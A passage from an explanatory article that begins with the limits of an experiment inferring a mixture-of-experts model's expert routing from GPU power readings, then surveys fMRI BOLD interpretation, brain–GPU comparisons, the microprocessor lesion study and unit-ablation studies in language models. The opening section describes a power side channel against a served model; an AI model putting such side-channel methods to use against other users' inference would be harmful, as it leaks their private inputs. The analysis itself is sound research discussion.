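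The FPGA was also much easier to measure than a GPU. It performed one multiplication at a time at 10 megahertz, and the test with shared coefficients used 6,400 traces per person, including the shams. A GPU performs thousands of multiplications at once, so the experiment doesn't show that a GPU's built-in sensor could reveal the same facts if the routing didn't differ. The classifier only learned to associate patterns of power with four known possibilities, and didn't recover the numbers in the state or show which of them were large.

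### What the routing distance leaves out

Z counts the choices that differ but doesn't identify the experts involved. If a model has 64 experts and the reference uses experts 1 to 6, there are 617,120 sets of six that would add exactly three groups. The GPU experiment sums this count over 320 combinations of layer and token, and its power signal estimates only the total. The same total could come from large differences in a few layers or small ones in many. *MoEcho* identified individual experts, but it required much more detailed signals.

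A large Z also doesn't mean that the target made the network more active. Six experts run for each of the target's tokens in every layer, regardless of the earlier text. The extra work comes from the differences between those experts and the reference's, so the same target would have a smaller Z if the reference text were more like the target's. Z doesn't measure whether the experts produced large values or whether replacing them would have changed the answer.

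The method depends on the identical reference sequences. On an ordinary server, the other sequences in a batch would come from different users and use different experts. If 15 other tokens each chose six of 64 experts at random, they would leave about 23% of the experts unused. The target would add between one and two experts per layer on average, and that number would depend on the other users' texts as much as on the target's. The observer also has to restore the target's memory and repeat the same tokens many times, which a service may not allow.

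Other programs on the same card would add to its power draw and could hide when the model's work ended. In the state-only test, the researchers removed the GPU's other partition and kept other jobs off the model's partition. They did not measure how much other programs would reduce the accuracy.

Faster software might weaken the signal without removing it. The tested program ran the experts one after another. In the energy study, a program that combined the experts' calculations was four to five times faster, but using fewer experts saved about the same share of energy with both programs. With faster software, an observer would probably need more repetitions to build up a one-second delay.

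The study has no known independent replication. Both GPU tests used one model, one A100 and the same 60 fictional authors, and the researchers ran the model themselves.

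## How brain imaging infers neural activity from blood flow and oxygen

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records the blood-oxygenation-level-dependent (BOLD) signal, and researchers infer from changes in it where brain activity has risen or fallen. Active neurons use more oxygen but also receive more blood, so the signal depends on the balance between the two. In 2026, neuroscientists were still arguing about how often that balance makes the signal move in the opposite direction to neural activity.

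### From neural activity to the BOLD signal

Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells, makes the magnetic field around blood vessels less even once it has given up its oxygen. This weakens the signal the scanner receives, so the BOLD signal rises when the amount of deoxygenated haemoglobin falls.

The signal usually rises where the brain is busy. Active neurons take oxygen out of the blood, but blood flow increases by more than they need. Researchers call the link between neural activity and blood flow neurovascular coupling. Fox and Raichle demonstrated the surplus in 1986 by stimulating people's sense of touch. The US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH, 2016) cites their result in lecture slides, which report that blood flow rose more than oxygen use and that the share of oxygen the tissue took from the blood fell by 19%.

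Suppose the blood delivers 100 units of oxygen to a piece of tissue, which uses 40 of them. Neural activity then raises oxygen use by 10% and blood flow by 20%. The blood now delivers 120 units and the tissue uses 44, or about 37%, down from 40%. A smaller share of the haemoglobin leaving the tissue is therefore deoxygenated, so the BOLD signal rises even though the tissue is using more oxygen.

The response is slow, peaking around six seconds after an event, according to *Multimodal Imaging of Human Brain Activity* (Blinowska, Müller-Putz and colleagues, 2009). At around 15 seconds, the signal dips below its starting level by about a sixth of the peak's height, then gradually recovers. Two events one second apart produce responses that overlap almost completely. The response to the second event can also be weaker if it closely follows the first, so the combined signal isn't always the sum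 of the two separate responses.

### The Davis model

A formula from 1998, the Davis model, predicts the BOLD signal from blood flow and oxygen use:

ΔS/S₀ = M × [1 − (F/F₀)^(α − β) × (O/O₀)^β]

The left side is the fractional change in the signal. F is blood flow, O is oxygen use, and the subscript 0 marks their values before the change. M is the largest possible rise, which would occur if all the haemoglobin were oxygenated. The exponent α describes how blood volume grows with flow, and β depends on the structure of the small vessels.

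Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, plotted the model with M = 5.5%, α = 0.23 and β = 1.3. In their example, oxygen use rises by 23% but flow by only about 5%. The formula gives

5.5% × [1 − 1.05^(−1.07) × 1.23^1.3] = 5.5% × (1 − 0.949 × 1.309) ≈ −1.3%.

The signal falls even though the tissue is using much more oxygen. If flow rose by 46%, twice the percentage rise in oxygen use, the same formula would give a 0.7% rise in the signal. The signal would not change if flow rose by about 29%. We can therefore infer the sign of the change in oxygen use from the sign of the BOLD change only if flow responds in the usual proportion.

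### How a voxel comes to count as active

An fMRI scanner divides the brain into small boxes called voxels, often cubes with sides of about 3 millimetres, and takes a reading from each one every second or two. The coloured regions on a published brain map usually come from a regression, called the general linear model, which tests whether each voxel's readings follow the timing of a task:

y(t) = b₀ + b₁ x(t) + Σ c_j n_j(t) + e(t)

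Here y(t) is the voxel's reading at time t, and x(t) is the signal the task should produce. The terms n_j(t) describe known disturbances such as head movement, and e(t) is whatever remains unexplained. The regression finds the values of b₀, b₁ and the c_j that fit the readings best. The coefficient b₁ measures how strongly the voxel's reading follows the expected signal.

In the simplest version, x(t) is 1 during the task and 0 otherwise. Researchers often combine this on-off pattern with the typical BOLD response, so that the predicted signal rises a few seconds after the task starts and falls a few seconds after it ends. De Riedmatten, Spencer and colleagues (2026) used both versions in *Characterising the Diffusion Functional Signature of Negative BOLD With Interleaved TMS‐fMRI*. Each person completed six cycles of 19.2 seconds of rest, 19.2 seconds of magnetic brain stimulation and 19.2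 seconds of recovery, while the scanner took an image every 1.2 seconds. The disturbance terms covered heartbeat, breathing and six measures of head movement.

The map depends on b₁ divided by its uncertainty. Suppose one voxel's reading rises from 1,000 to 1,004 during the task, with an uncertainty of 1, while another's rises from 1,000 to 1,010, with an uncertainty of 8. The first voxel scores 4 and the second scores 1.25. At the threshold of 2.3 that de Riedmatten and colleagues used, only the first would count as active, although the second changed more.

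A threshold of 2.3 lets through about 1% of voxels that don't respond. In a scan of 50,000 voxels, that would produce more than 500 false alarms, so researchers usually add a further condition. De Riedmatten and colleagues accepted only clusters of neighbouring voxels that were too large to be likely by chance.

An "active" voxel is therefore one whose signal differed reliably between two conditions. Neurons also fire at rest, and a region that has the same level of neural activity in both conditions will not appear on the map. The comparison condition serves much the same purpose as the sham runs in the GPU experiment. A voxel below the threshold may also have responded too weakly or irregularly for the test to detect.

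### What kind of neural activity BOLD follows

Even where the BOLD signal rises as expected, it does not show what the neurons were doing. In 2001, Logothetis and colleagues recorded electrical activity in monkeys' brains during fMRI and compared BOLD with spikes and local field potentials. Spikes are the pulses that neurons send to other neurons. Local field potentials are slower voltage changes in the surrounding tissue, which mostly reflect the inputs to many nearby neurons. BOLD followed both but matched the local field potentials better. As Blinowska and colleagues explain, this suggests that BOLD reflects the input to an area and the processing within it more than the output that area sends elsewhere.

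Energy use partly supports this view. Blinowska and colleagues cite estimates that spikes account for only 3% of the energy the cortex uses at rest, and that up to 95% of a local increase in blood flow may depend on activity in the neurons that receive signals. They also cite a study that found BOLD correlated with spiking. But the two kinds of activity usually rise together, so a correlation with one doesn't rule out the other.

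If BOLD mainly follows input, a region could receive and process many signals and appear clearly on the map, yet have little effect on the rest of the brain. The signal is closer to evidence of strong activation than of contribution. It also combines the activity of many neurons, and Blinowska and colleagues estimate that a typical voxel contains at least a million. They describe it as an open problem whether fMRI can distinguish a small change in many neurons from a large change in a few.

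Inhibition also makes blood flow harder to interpret, because neurons use energy to suppress each other as well as to excite each other. In one experiment on the cerebellum, blood flow rose by similar amounts whether researchers stimulated excitatory or inhibitory pathways. But suppression can also reduce a region's total activity, and therefore its blood flow. Simulations suggest that inhibition can raise or lower the BOLD signal, depending on how the neurons are connected and how active they already are.

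Other measures of brain activity respond to different properties of the same neurons. Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages on the scalp, where signals add up best if neurons act in step. The total signal from synchronised neurons grows with their number, but from unsynchronised ones only with the square root of their number. Blinowska and colleagues give the example of an electrode within range of 100 million neurons, 1% of them synchronised. That 1% contributes

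1,000,000 / √99,000,000 ≈ 100

times as much as the other 99%. A change in timing could therefore have a large effect on EEG while the overall level of activity, and perhaps BOLD, stayed the same.

### When the signal falls

Researchers often interpret a negative BOLD response as a sign of reduced activity. Recordings from animals support this in some cases. In the visual cortex, for example, a negative response outside the stimulated area coincided with local field potentials below their spontaneous level. But de Riedmatten and colleagues describe several ways in which the signal could fall. With the values used above, the Davis model gives nearly the same result for all three of these invented cases:

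| Possible cause | Change in flow | Change in oxygen use | BOLD change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inhibition narrows the vessels | −10% | −5% | −0.3% |
| Activity rises faster than the blood supply | +5% | +8% | −0.3% |
| Neighbouring regions draw blood away | −5% | 0% | −0.3% |

Neural activity falls in the first case, rises in the second and stays the same in the third. De Riedmatten and colleagues consider the third explanation less likely than the others, though researchers often mention it.

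They also used a second type of scan, which measures how freely water moves through the tissue. Cells seem to swell slightly when they are excited, which restricts the water's movement. The researchers stimulated the right motor cortex with magnetic pulses slightly too weak to make the hand twitch. BOLD fell in the corresponding region on the left, as in earlier studies, but the measure of water movement did not change. This suggests that any change in cell shape was very small. But the test included only 11 people, and nobody had yet established how inhibition should affect such a scan.

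### Comparing BOLD with oxygen use

Epp and colleagues tested the usual interpretation of BOLD across most of the human cortex. Of the 40 people they scanned, 30 completed four conditions: an arithmetic task, a memory task, an easy letter task and rest. The other ten did only the arithmetic and letter tasks. In the arithmetic task, participants completed sequences such as 33, 38, 48 and 63, in which the steps grow by a fixed amount. In the memory task, they recalled events from their own lives.

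For each condition, the researchers estimated oxygen use with Fick's principle:

oxygen use = extraction fraction × blood flow × arterial oxygen content

The extraction fraction, the share of oxygen that the tissue takes from the blood, averaged 0.39. The researchers measured blood flow by using the scanner to magnetically label blood on its way into the brain. They calculated extraction from how the magnetic signal decayed and from blood volume, which they measured with an injected contrast agent. They determined the arterial oxygen content from blood samples and an oxygen saturation sensor.

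In regions where BOLD was higher during arithmetic than during the letter task, blood flow and oxygen use also rose, as expected. The average increases were 0.37% for BOLD, 6.5% for flow and 3.1% for oxygen use. Where BOLD fell, by an average of 0.26%, neither flow nor oxygen use changed significantly.

The results for individual voxels were more surprising. Among voxels with a significant BOLD change, Epp and colleagues counted those in which the estimated oxygen use moved in the opposite direction:

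| Comparison | Positive BOLD, lower oxygen use | Negative BOLD, higher oxygen use |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and letter task | 31% | 66% |
| Arithmetic and rest | 36% | 52% |
| Memory and letter task | 12% | 54% |

They summarise this as about 40% of voxels with significant BOLD changes. The mismatches occurred throughout the cortex and were as common among strong BOLD responses as among weak ones. Where BOLD and oxygen use moved in opposite directions, the tissue met its changing need for oxygen mainly by extracting a larger or smaller share of the blood's oxygen. Elsewhere, it met that need mainly through changes in blood flow.

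The most informative comparison is within voxels where BOLD rose during the memory task and fell during arithmetic. During the memory task, BOLD rose by 0.32% and oxygen use by 3.5%. During arithmetic, BOLD fell by 0.29%, but oxygen use still rose by 1.7%. Someone with only the BOLD data would probably have concluded that arithmetic reduced activity in these voxels. A permanent feature of the voxels, such as a large vein, can't easily explain the mismatch, because BOLD and oxygen use rose together in the same tissue during the memory task.

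The blood flow and BOLD scans used different voxel sizes, which could have created false mismatches. Epp and colleagues therefore repeated the study with matching voxel sizes in ten other people and again found a mismatch in 40% of voxels.

### How a small error can reverse the result

Epp and colleagues estimated oxygen use through a model with several noisy inputs rather than measuring it directly, and they didn't record any neurons. To reduce the noise in single voxels, they calculated the change in oxygen extraction from the BOLD signal, which makes the sign of the result very sensitive to the blood flow measurement.

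With their average values, and ignoring changes in blood volume, a BOLD rise of 0.37% corresponds to a fall in extraction of about 2.3%. The estimated oxygen use then rises only if measured flow rises by more than about 2.4%. If flow in a voxel rises by 6% but is measured as rising by 2%, the voxel's oxygen use will appear to have fallen when it has actually risen.

For negative responses, the margin is even smaller. A BOLD fall of 0.26% corresponds to a rise in oxygen extraction of about 1.6%, so the estimate will show higher oxygen use unless the scan detects a fall in flow of more than 1.6%. If the scan misses a small fall in flow, the voxel counts as a mismatch.

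Epp and colleagues checked whether their method could detect falls in flow. It measured changes between −9% and +27%, and the pattern of reduced flow during arithmetic resembled that in an earlier study using positron emission tomography (PET), which follows radioactive tracers. These checks show that the method can detect decreases in whole regions, but not that it gets the sign right in a single voxel. Epp and colleagues also calculated oxygen use with the Davis model and found a similar share of mismatches, but the calculation uses the same BOLD and flow data, so it provides less support than an independent measurement would.

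### The reanalysis of 2026

Before the reanalysis appeared, Alexander Huth simulated a brain in which BOLD and oxygen use always moved in the same direction. After he added a moderate amount of noise, about 40% of voxels showed a mismatch. Noise could therefore have produced the published figure, though the simulation can't establish whether it did.

*Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty* (Goltermann, Huth and Büchel, 2026) then reanalysed the original data from the arithmetic and letter tasks, which were complete for 38 of the 40 people. The original approach gave a mismatch in about 35% of voxels. The paper's objection was that this approach used only the sign of the group's average. If the average change in oxygen use is −5% but individual estimates range from −50% to +40%, the minus sign is very weak evidence that oxygen use fell.

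In voxels with a significant BOLD change, the standard deviation between people in the change in oxygen use was typically 3.72 times the average change, compared with 1.63 times for BOLD. The uncertainty of an average over 38 people is the standard deviation divided by √38, so a typical change in oxygen use was only about 1.7 times its uncertainty, below the usual threshold of about 2 for statistical significance. The comparison somewhat favors BOLD, because these voxels were selected for their consistent BOLD response. Across all cortical voxels, the relative variation was only 26% higher for oxygen use than for BOLD.

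Goltermann and colleagues then classified a voxel only if its change in oxygen use was itself statistically significant:

| Voxels | Same direction | Opposite direction | No significant change in oxygen use |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with a significant BOLD change | 17.4% | 5.4% | 77.2% |
| Positive BOLD | 26.0% | 0.4% | 73.6% |
| Negative BOLD | 1.7% | 14.6% | 83.7% |

They concluded that most of the reported mismatches reflect uncertainty in the estimates of oxygen use. This is convincing for positive responses, where BOLD and oxygen use moved in the same direction in more than 98% of the voxels they could classify. But for negative responses, oxygen use rose in about 90% of the voxels they could classify. The reanalysis therefore strengthens the case for reading a positive response as increased oxygen use, but it does not support the usual reading of a negative response as decreased oxygen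 use.

eLife published *Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty* with public reviews, and its editors called the case convincing. One reviewer pointed out that the 77.2% may include both voxels in which oxygen use truly didn't change and voxels in which the study was too small to detect a change. The reviewer also mentioned a separate published comment by Chen and colleagues and listed other criticisms of the original study, including its choice of which voxels to count.

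The second reviewer noted that Goltermann and colleagues had calculated oxygen use differently from Epp and colleagues, who had chosen their method to limit errors. Some of the extra variation may therefore come from the reanalysis. The reviewer also suggested that the original measurements could underestimate blood flow in some voxels. The blood was measured 1.8 seconds after it was labelled, which may be too long a delay for young adults, whose blood probably arrives sooner. Unlike random noise, this bias would not average out over more people, and it could explain some of the mismatches that remained significant.

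### An artificial network measured like a brain

Researchers can't settle such a dispute by looking up the true activity of a million neurons in a human voxel, but they can look up the activity of the units in an artificial network. *Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements* (Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen, 2016) used AlexNet, an artificial network that recognises objects in photographs, in place of the brain. The researchers recorded its units in software and averaged the activations of neighbouring units to simulate fMRI voxel measurements.

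Averaging the activity in a voxel can hide some differences between neural responses while preserving others, which distorts how similar the responses appear. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen illustrate this with the visual cortex, where neighbouring neurons respond to lines at different angles. Suppose half the neurons in a voxel respond to horizontal bars and half to vertical ones. The two kinds of bar activate completely different neurons but produce the same voxel average. Moving a bar to another part of the image activates a different voxel, so the change of position is easy to detect. In an extreme case, the pairs of images that produce the most different neural activity can produce the most similar voxel averages.

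Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen then tried to infer which of AlexNet's five convolutional layers had produced a set of simulated fMRI data. They simulated both the activity of each layer and the effect of measuring it, allowing for uncertainty about how widely a voxel averages activity. By comparing these predictions with the data, they identified the right layer in every case, even with substantial noise. Correlation power analysis similarly predicts the signal that each candidate value would cause. The AlexNet test was easier than interpreting real fMRI data in that the correct answer was always among the five candidates, whereas nobody has a complete list of the computations a brain might be performing.

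### Brain and machine compared

The most useful comparison is between fMRI and a GPU's built-in power sensor, because both take slow readings that combine the activity of many components.

| | fMRI | Whole-GPU power |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the signal | Less deoxygenated haemoglobin, because flow rises more than oxygen use | Electricity used for switching bits and moving data, plus static power |
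| Delay | Peak after about 6 seconds | Up to about 100 milliseconds between new values on an A100, with averaging over a full second on some cards |
| Spatial resolution | Voxels of a few millimetres, each with about a million neurons | None: one value for the whole card |
| Temporal resolution | An image every second or two, blurred over several seconds | On an A100, a 25-millisecond average every 100 milliseconds |
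| Regulation that can mask or reverse the signal | Control of blood flow | Control of clock frequency, voltage and power |
| Calibration | Carbon dioxide in the air a person breathes, which changes flow separately from oxygen use; comparison with PET | An external power meter; runs with known inputs on the same card |
| Access to ground truth | Electrodes, mostly in animals and for few neurons at a time | A complete software record, if the experimenter controls the model |

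A voxel's signal and a power reading both reflect a total, and different patterns of activity can produce the same total. We can't tell from a voxel's signal whether a subject is seeing horizontal or vertical bars if equal numbers of its neurons respond to each, and we can't tell two layers apart from a power reading if they draw the same power. Interpreting either signal also requires a comparison condition, because neither falls to zero when the task stops.

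Throttling can keep extra work from showing up in a GPU's power readings, and blood flow in the brain also responds to more than local neural activity. The Transmitter's *Arousal neurons' activity explains brain's blood flow dynamics in mice* reports that flow in mice also follows the animal's level of arousal. If one task in an fMRI study is more exciting than another, blood flow could differ between them in ways that don't match the local differences in neural activity. An experimenter can often fix a GPU's clock to remove the effect of changing speed, but can't hold a volunteer's blood flow constant.

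GPU power, however, is a rate of energy use, so it is more like the brain's oxygen use than like BOLD. BOLD depends on the difference between oxygen supply and use, and can fall while use rises. The GPU's temperature would be a closer match for BOLD, because it depends on both how much heat the chip produces and how fast the fan removes it. If the fan speeds up enough, the chip can cool while working harder. Power does not depend on a similar surplus of supply over use, but it is a poor guide to strong activation for other reasons.

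A neuron stays in one place, so a map of the brain can show which group of neurons responded even if the timing is poor. A GPU uses the same circuits to compute one layer after another. A detailed map of power across the chip would show which circuits were busy, but identifying the layer they were computing would still require precise timing. Slow measurement is therefore less of a problem for fMRI than for a GPU's power sensor. The main exceptions are systems whose components have fixed places, such as MoE models with different experts on different GPUs.

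Repeating a measurement helps far more with machines than with people, because a model can start every run in the same state. Epp and colleagues presented each condition four times during the BOLD scans and combined the results of 40 people, whose brains differ in shape and blood supply. Participants can also tire, become bored or get better at a task. With a model, an experimenter can restore the same memory before every run and give it the same tokens, as Weimin Fu and colleagues did, though the GPU's temperature and clock may still change.

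An experimenter with access to the model can also record the machine's inner state during a run and replay it later. If someone claims that a rise in power came from a certain layer, the experimenter can check the recorded activations, change that layer's input and measure the power again. Researchers can rarely check a reverse inference from a brain scan this way. In the dispute over the 40% figure, both sides compared BOLD with an estimate of oxygen use, which is also a proxy for neural activity.

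## What a complete record of activity shows about function

For some machines, researchers have an exact record of every component's activity, with no noise, delay or averaging. Several groups have analysed such records with the methods they use on brain data. Their results suggest how much an observer could explain with a perfect proxy for activity.

### A chip with every transistor recorded

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the MOS 6502, the processor in early home computers such as the Apple I. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors, the switches that carry out its computations. This let Jonas and Kording simulate the chip and record the state of every transistor while it started the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

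Engineers know exactly how this chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then changes a number in one of its registers or exchanges data with the outside world. An arithmetic unit does the additions. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether standard methods from neuroscience would lead to this description.

Neuroscientists often plot a tuning curve, which shows how a neuron's firing rate depends on something like the brightness of an image. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a "spike" and plotted each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors responded strongly to brightness, but none of the five they present is directly involved in setting the pixel's brightness. The relation probably arose because the games showed different pictures and ran different computations at different stages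 of starting up.

They also added up the switching in small regions of the chip and smoothed the result, to imitate local field potentials and BOLD. These regional averages looked much like brain signals, and each region had its own rhythms. The rhythms were by-products of the computation and gave little indication of how information flowed through the chip, though researchers who saw them in a brain might take them as a clue to how regions communicate.

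The averages were slightly more useful for working out which regions influence each other. The test was whether one region's past activity helped to predict another's. This test correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, a register that holds the results of arithmetic. But in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers, and in Donkey Kong it wrongly indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

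A further analysis of all the transistors together found patterns that matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both findings are correct, but they don't explain how the chip adds two numbers.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording then removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started.

| Effect of removing the transistor | Number of transistors |
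|---|---|
| All three games still started | 1,565 |
| No game started | 1,560 |
| One or two games failed to start | 385 (the remainder) |

Disabling some transistors stopped only one game. Those transistors belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use, so Jonas and Kording call it grossly misleading to conclude that the chip has Donkey Kong transistors.

In an invented example, removing a transistor stops an adder from carrying a 1 out of the last binary place. The chip still adds 4 and 1 correctly (100 + 001 = 101), because this sum needs no carry, but it gets 000 instead of 010 for 1 + 1. If Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that needs this carry when it starts, removing the transistor will stop only Donkey Kong. A fourth game that needs the carry to start would also fail, even if it had nothing else in common with Donkey Kong.

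Donkey Kong needs the transistor in this example, but we can't tell from this what the transistor does or whether a new game will need it. If we also know that the transistor passes on a carry, we can predict which programs will fail without it.

The 1,565 removals that had no effect are also hard to interpret. Jonas and Kording simulated only the start of each game, so some of these transistors may matter later. If two transistors can each perform the other's function, removing one at a time will make both look unnecessary.

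Jonas and Kording suggest that the removals would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. Researchers could then have linked a failure to that operation rather than to a whole game. They add that neuroscientists have the same difficulty, because tasks that use only one of the brain's abilities are extremely hard to design.

### The neuroscientists and the computer

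Brown (2014) had already made a similar argument with a parable in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*. A group of neuroscientists find a computer, and each uses a familiar method to try to work out how it operates.

| Imagined scientist | What the scientist measures | What the scientist finds |
|---|---|---|
| EEG researcher | Voltages across the motherboard and case | The disk controller is more active when the computer uses its disk |
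| Imaging researchers | Heat from each part | Arithmetic warms parts of the processor, and storing data involves the memory |
| Neurophysiologist | Voltage at single points in a circuit | One point responds to certain numbers |
| Neuropsychologist | What computers can still do after hammer blows | Computers with display faults have damage to the video card |

The findings are mostly true, and some are useful. The imaging researchers learn to diagnose broken disk controllers in other machines by comparing 25 normal computers with 25 that have the fault. But they couldn't build a computer from what they know.

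The neurophysiologist comes closest to describing the computation. They find that the point in the circuit is active only when a particular bit of a number is on, and conclude that this part of the processor represents numbers. This description is reasonable but doesn't explain how the processor multiplies them.

The heat measurements are the ones most like readings from a GPU's power or temperature sensor. They show which part of the machine is working, and the imaging researchers use them to find parts that heat up together. Even the idle computer has such a "network", because it occasionally moves data between memory and disk. More precise readings would improve this map but would not explain the program that caused the heat.

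The neuropsychologist identifies the video card's job. Removing the card works better than removing single transistors because the card is a whole module that engineers built for one purpose. Jonas and Kording also accept that removing an entire graphics chip could separate some functions, but they don't think locating a function amounts to understanding it.

Brown argues that neuroscientists need explicit models of how a mechanism could produce the behaviour, and experiments that could prove those models wrong. He does not conclude that the brain is a computer.

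### Is a chip a fair comparison?

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a brain is very different from a 1970s microprocessor. Neurons are slower and noisier than transistors, have far more inputs and work in parallel on a much larger scale. The brain also evolved, while a small team designed the chip in a few years. Jonas and Kording therefore advise caution in generalising from the chip to the brain. But they point out that the chip should have been the easier case, because it is small, has only one type of transistor and behaves the same way every time.

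The comparison with a microprocessor is weaker for trained neural networks. Donkey Kong and Space Invaders differ mainly in the program held in memory, and the processor runs both on the same general-purpose circuits, so a transistor specific to Donkey Kong was always unlikely. A language model has no separate program for each task. Training stores what the model has learned in its weights, and those weights belong to particular units, so a unit could specialise in grammar or arithmetic.

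Researchers can test directly whether training produces such units, because they can record every activation in a language model and remove any unit.

### Brain-style maps of a language model

In an early attempt, *On Functional Activations in Deep Neural Networks*, Nencka, Muftuler and colleagues (2023) studied Galactica-125M, a small language model from Meta, using a design like that of an fMRI study. Each experiment alternated ten "task" prompts on one topic (political science, medical imaging, palaeontology, archaeology or pathology) with eleven prompts on other subjects. Two control experiments used random topics or random words.

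The model wrote up to ten tokens after each prompt, and the researchers saved 259,744 values from throughout the network for every token. They tested each value separately with a general linear model, the regression used in fMRI. As fMRI studies do with voxels, they counted a value as active if it differed between the two kinds of prompt.

The maps for different topics overlapped, and those for the two medical subjects, medical imaging and pathology, overlapped most. Nencka and colleagues ran all the experiments five times with new prompts. Maps of the same topic from different runs overlapped much more than maps of different topics.

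They also tried to identify the topic of a run from its map. For each topic, they left out one run and made a template from the values that were active in at least three of the other four. They then calculated the share of each template that was active in the omitted run. For all five topics, the correct template had the highest share. The method failed for the random prompts, which had no consistently active values and therefore no template.

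This is good evidence that the activations carried information about the topic, but it doesn't show what the model was doing with that information. Prompts about fossils contain different words from other prompts, and that difference could have produced most of the map.

The regression results may also be less certain than they appear, because the analysis treated each token as a separate observation even though the ten tokens after a prompt all depend on the same text. An experiment with up to 210 tokens had only 21 prompts, so its evidence was probably closer to 21 independent observations than to 210. The repeated runs reduce this concern, because a pattern caused by a few unusual prompts shouldn't reappear with new ones.

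Nencka and colleagues suggested that removing parts of the network outside a map could produce a smaller model for a particular task. They did not test this, so their study can't show whether the model needed any of the mapped values.

### Removing the units that respond

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, combined mapping with removal. They borrowed a localizer from neuroscience, a standard pair of conditions compared to find the brain regions that respond to something. They gave their models 240 English sentences and 240 strings of invented words, such as "ot momp vo detlerence". In each model, they labelled the units whose activity increased most reliably for real sentences "language units". A unit here is one number in the vector that leaves a layer, not a unit inside a feed-forward block. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 such units.

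The researchers removed language units from ten models, between 0.125% and 1% of each model's units, and tested the models' command of language. As a control, they removed three random sets of the same size from each model. Removing 0.125% of units (about 164 in Llama) reduced performance with an effect size of 0.8 for language units and 0.1 for random units. Effect size here is the change divided by the scores' standard deviation, and researchers usually call 0.8 large and 0.2 small.

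The effect was obvious when the researchers prompted five models with "The quick brown fox". With a random 1% of units removed, four models still continued with "jumps over the lazy dog", and the fifth wrote about a lamb. All five produced nonsense when the 1% removed were the units identified as language units.

The random control rules out that removing any 164 units would do the same damage. But although the two sets have the same number of units, their activations may differ in size. A random set would seldom include any of the few enormous activations that can break a model when deleted. A control set matched for typical activation size would show whether the damage came from the units' response to language or from the loss of large values.

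AlKhamissi and colleagues also note that a model without its language units can't understand a question in words, so it fails at any task posed in text. In this respect, the units resemble the 1,560 transistors whose removal stopped every game. The test shows that the units are necessary for language tasks, but not that they are specific to language. Better evidence of that is that they responded more strongly to sentences than to equations or computer code.

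*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports a smaller test of the same kind on parts of speech in Llama 3. Removing the units most closely linked to verbs disrupted 46.3% of verbs, while removing random units disrupted 4.5%. For nouns, the figures were 22.3% and 4.9%.

### When the most responsive units aren't the ones that matter

The localizer was much less successful for reasoning. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for units that responded more to hard sums than to easy ones. They also looked for units involved in theory of mind, the ability to reason about other people's beliefs, by finding ones that responded to stories about false beliefs. Removing these units had the expected effect in only three of ten models for mathematics and four of ten for theory of mind.

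In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on 11 language models and five models that also process images, with up to 90 billion parameters. They removed the 1% of units the localizer ranked as most active, then compared the effect with that of removing the least active 1% and of removing each of 15 random sets per model.

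Removing the most active units did not reduce performance significantly more than the controls did on any of the six tests. On one set of mathematics problems, removing the least active units reduced performance significantly more than removing the most active units or random ones. On all three tests of theory of mind, removing the units chosen for mathematics reduced performance more than removing those chosen for theory of mind.

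These results give reason to doubt that strong activation shows which units contribute to a task. Jamaa and colleagues had the activations themselves rather than a power reading, and still couldn't use them to find the units that mattered. The localizer may have been part of the problem, since it used only ten stories about false beliefs and ten about outdated photographs, and the arithmetic included only addition and subtraction. The method might have found better candidates with a wider range of examples.

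### Choosing units by their effect on the answer

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) had more success with a method based on both a unit's response and its effect. The study covered units inside the feed-forward blocks of six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Its 46 tasks spanned language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

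Each problem came in two versions that differed slightly but had different answers. "The keys on the table" requires "are", for example, while "The key on the table" requires "is". The researchers gave each unit a score:

score = (z − z′) × g

Here z and z′ are the unit's activations for the two versions, and g is how much the model's preference for the correct answer changes when the unit's activation rises slightly.

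Suppose one unit's activation is 3.0 for "keys" and 1.0 for "key", but changing it has no effect on the verb, so g is 0 and the unit scores 2.0 × 0 = 0. A second unit's activation is 1.2 for "keys" and 1.0 for "key", and its g is 2, so it scores 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. A map of activity would highlight the first unit, although only the second affects the verb. A perfect record of activations provides z and z′ but not g, which depends on the weights of all the later layers.

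Han and colleagues kept the 0.1% of units with the highest scores for each task, between 1,311 and 2,523 units per model. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of units kept for both divided by the number kept for at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

The score is only an estimate of a unit's effect, so they also tested the units directly. They took the units chosen for one task and changed them during another, giving each unit the activation it would have had for the other version of the problem. This lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9% when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5% when they came from different domains. The results by domain were:

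| Domain of the chosen units | Fall in accuracy on other tasks in the domain | Fall in accuracy on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Less than 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Here, units chosen for one task usually mattered to other tasks of the same kind. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports a similar pattern within grammar. A Donkey Kong transistor would probably fail this kind of test, because its importance to one game is weak evidence that it matters to others.

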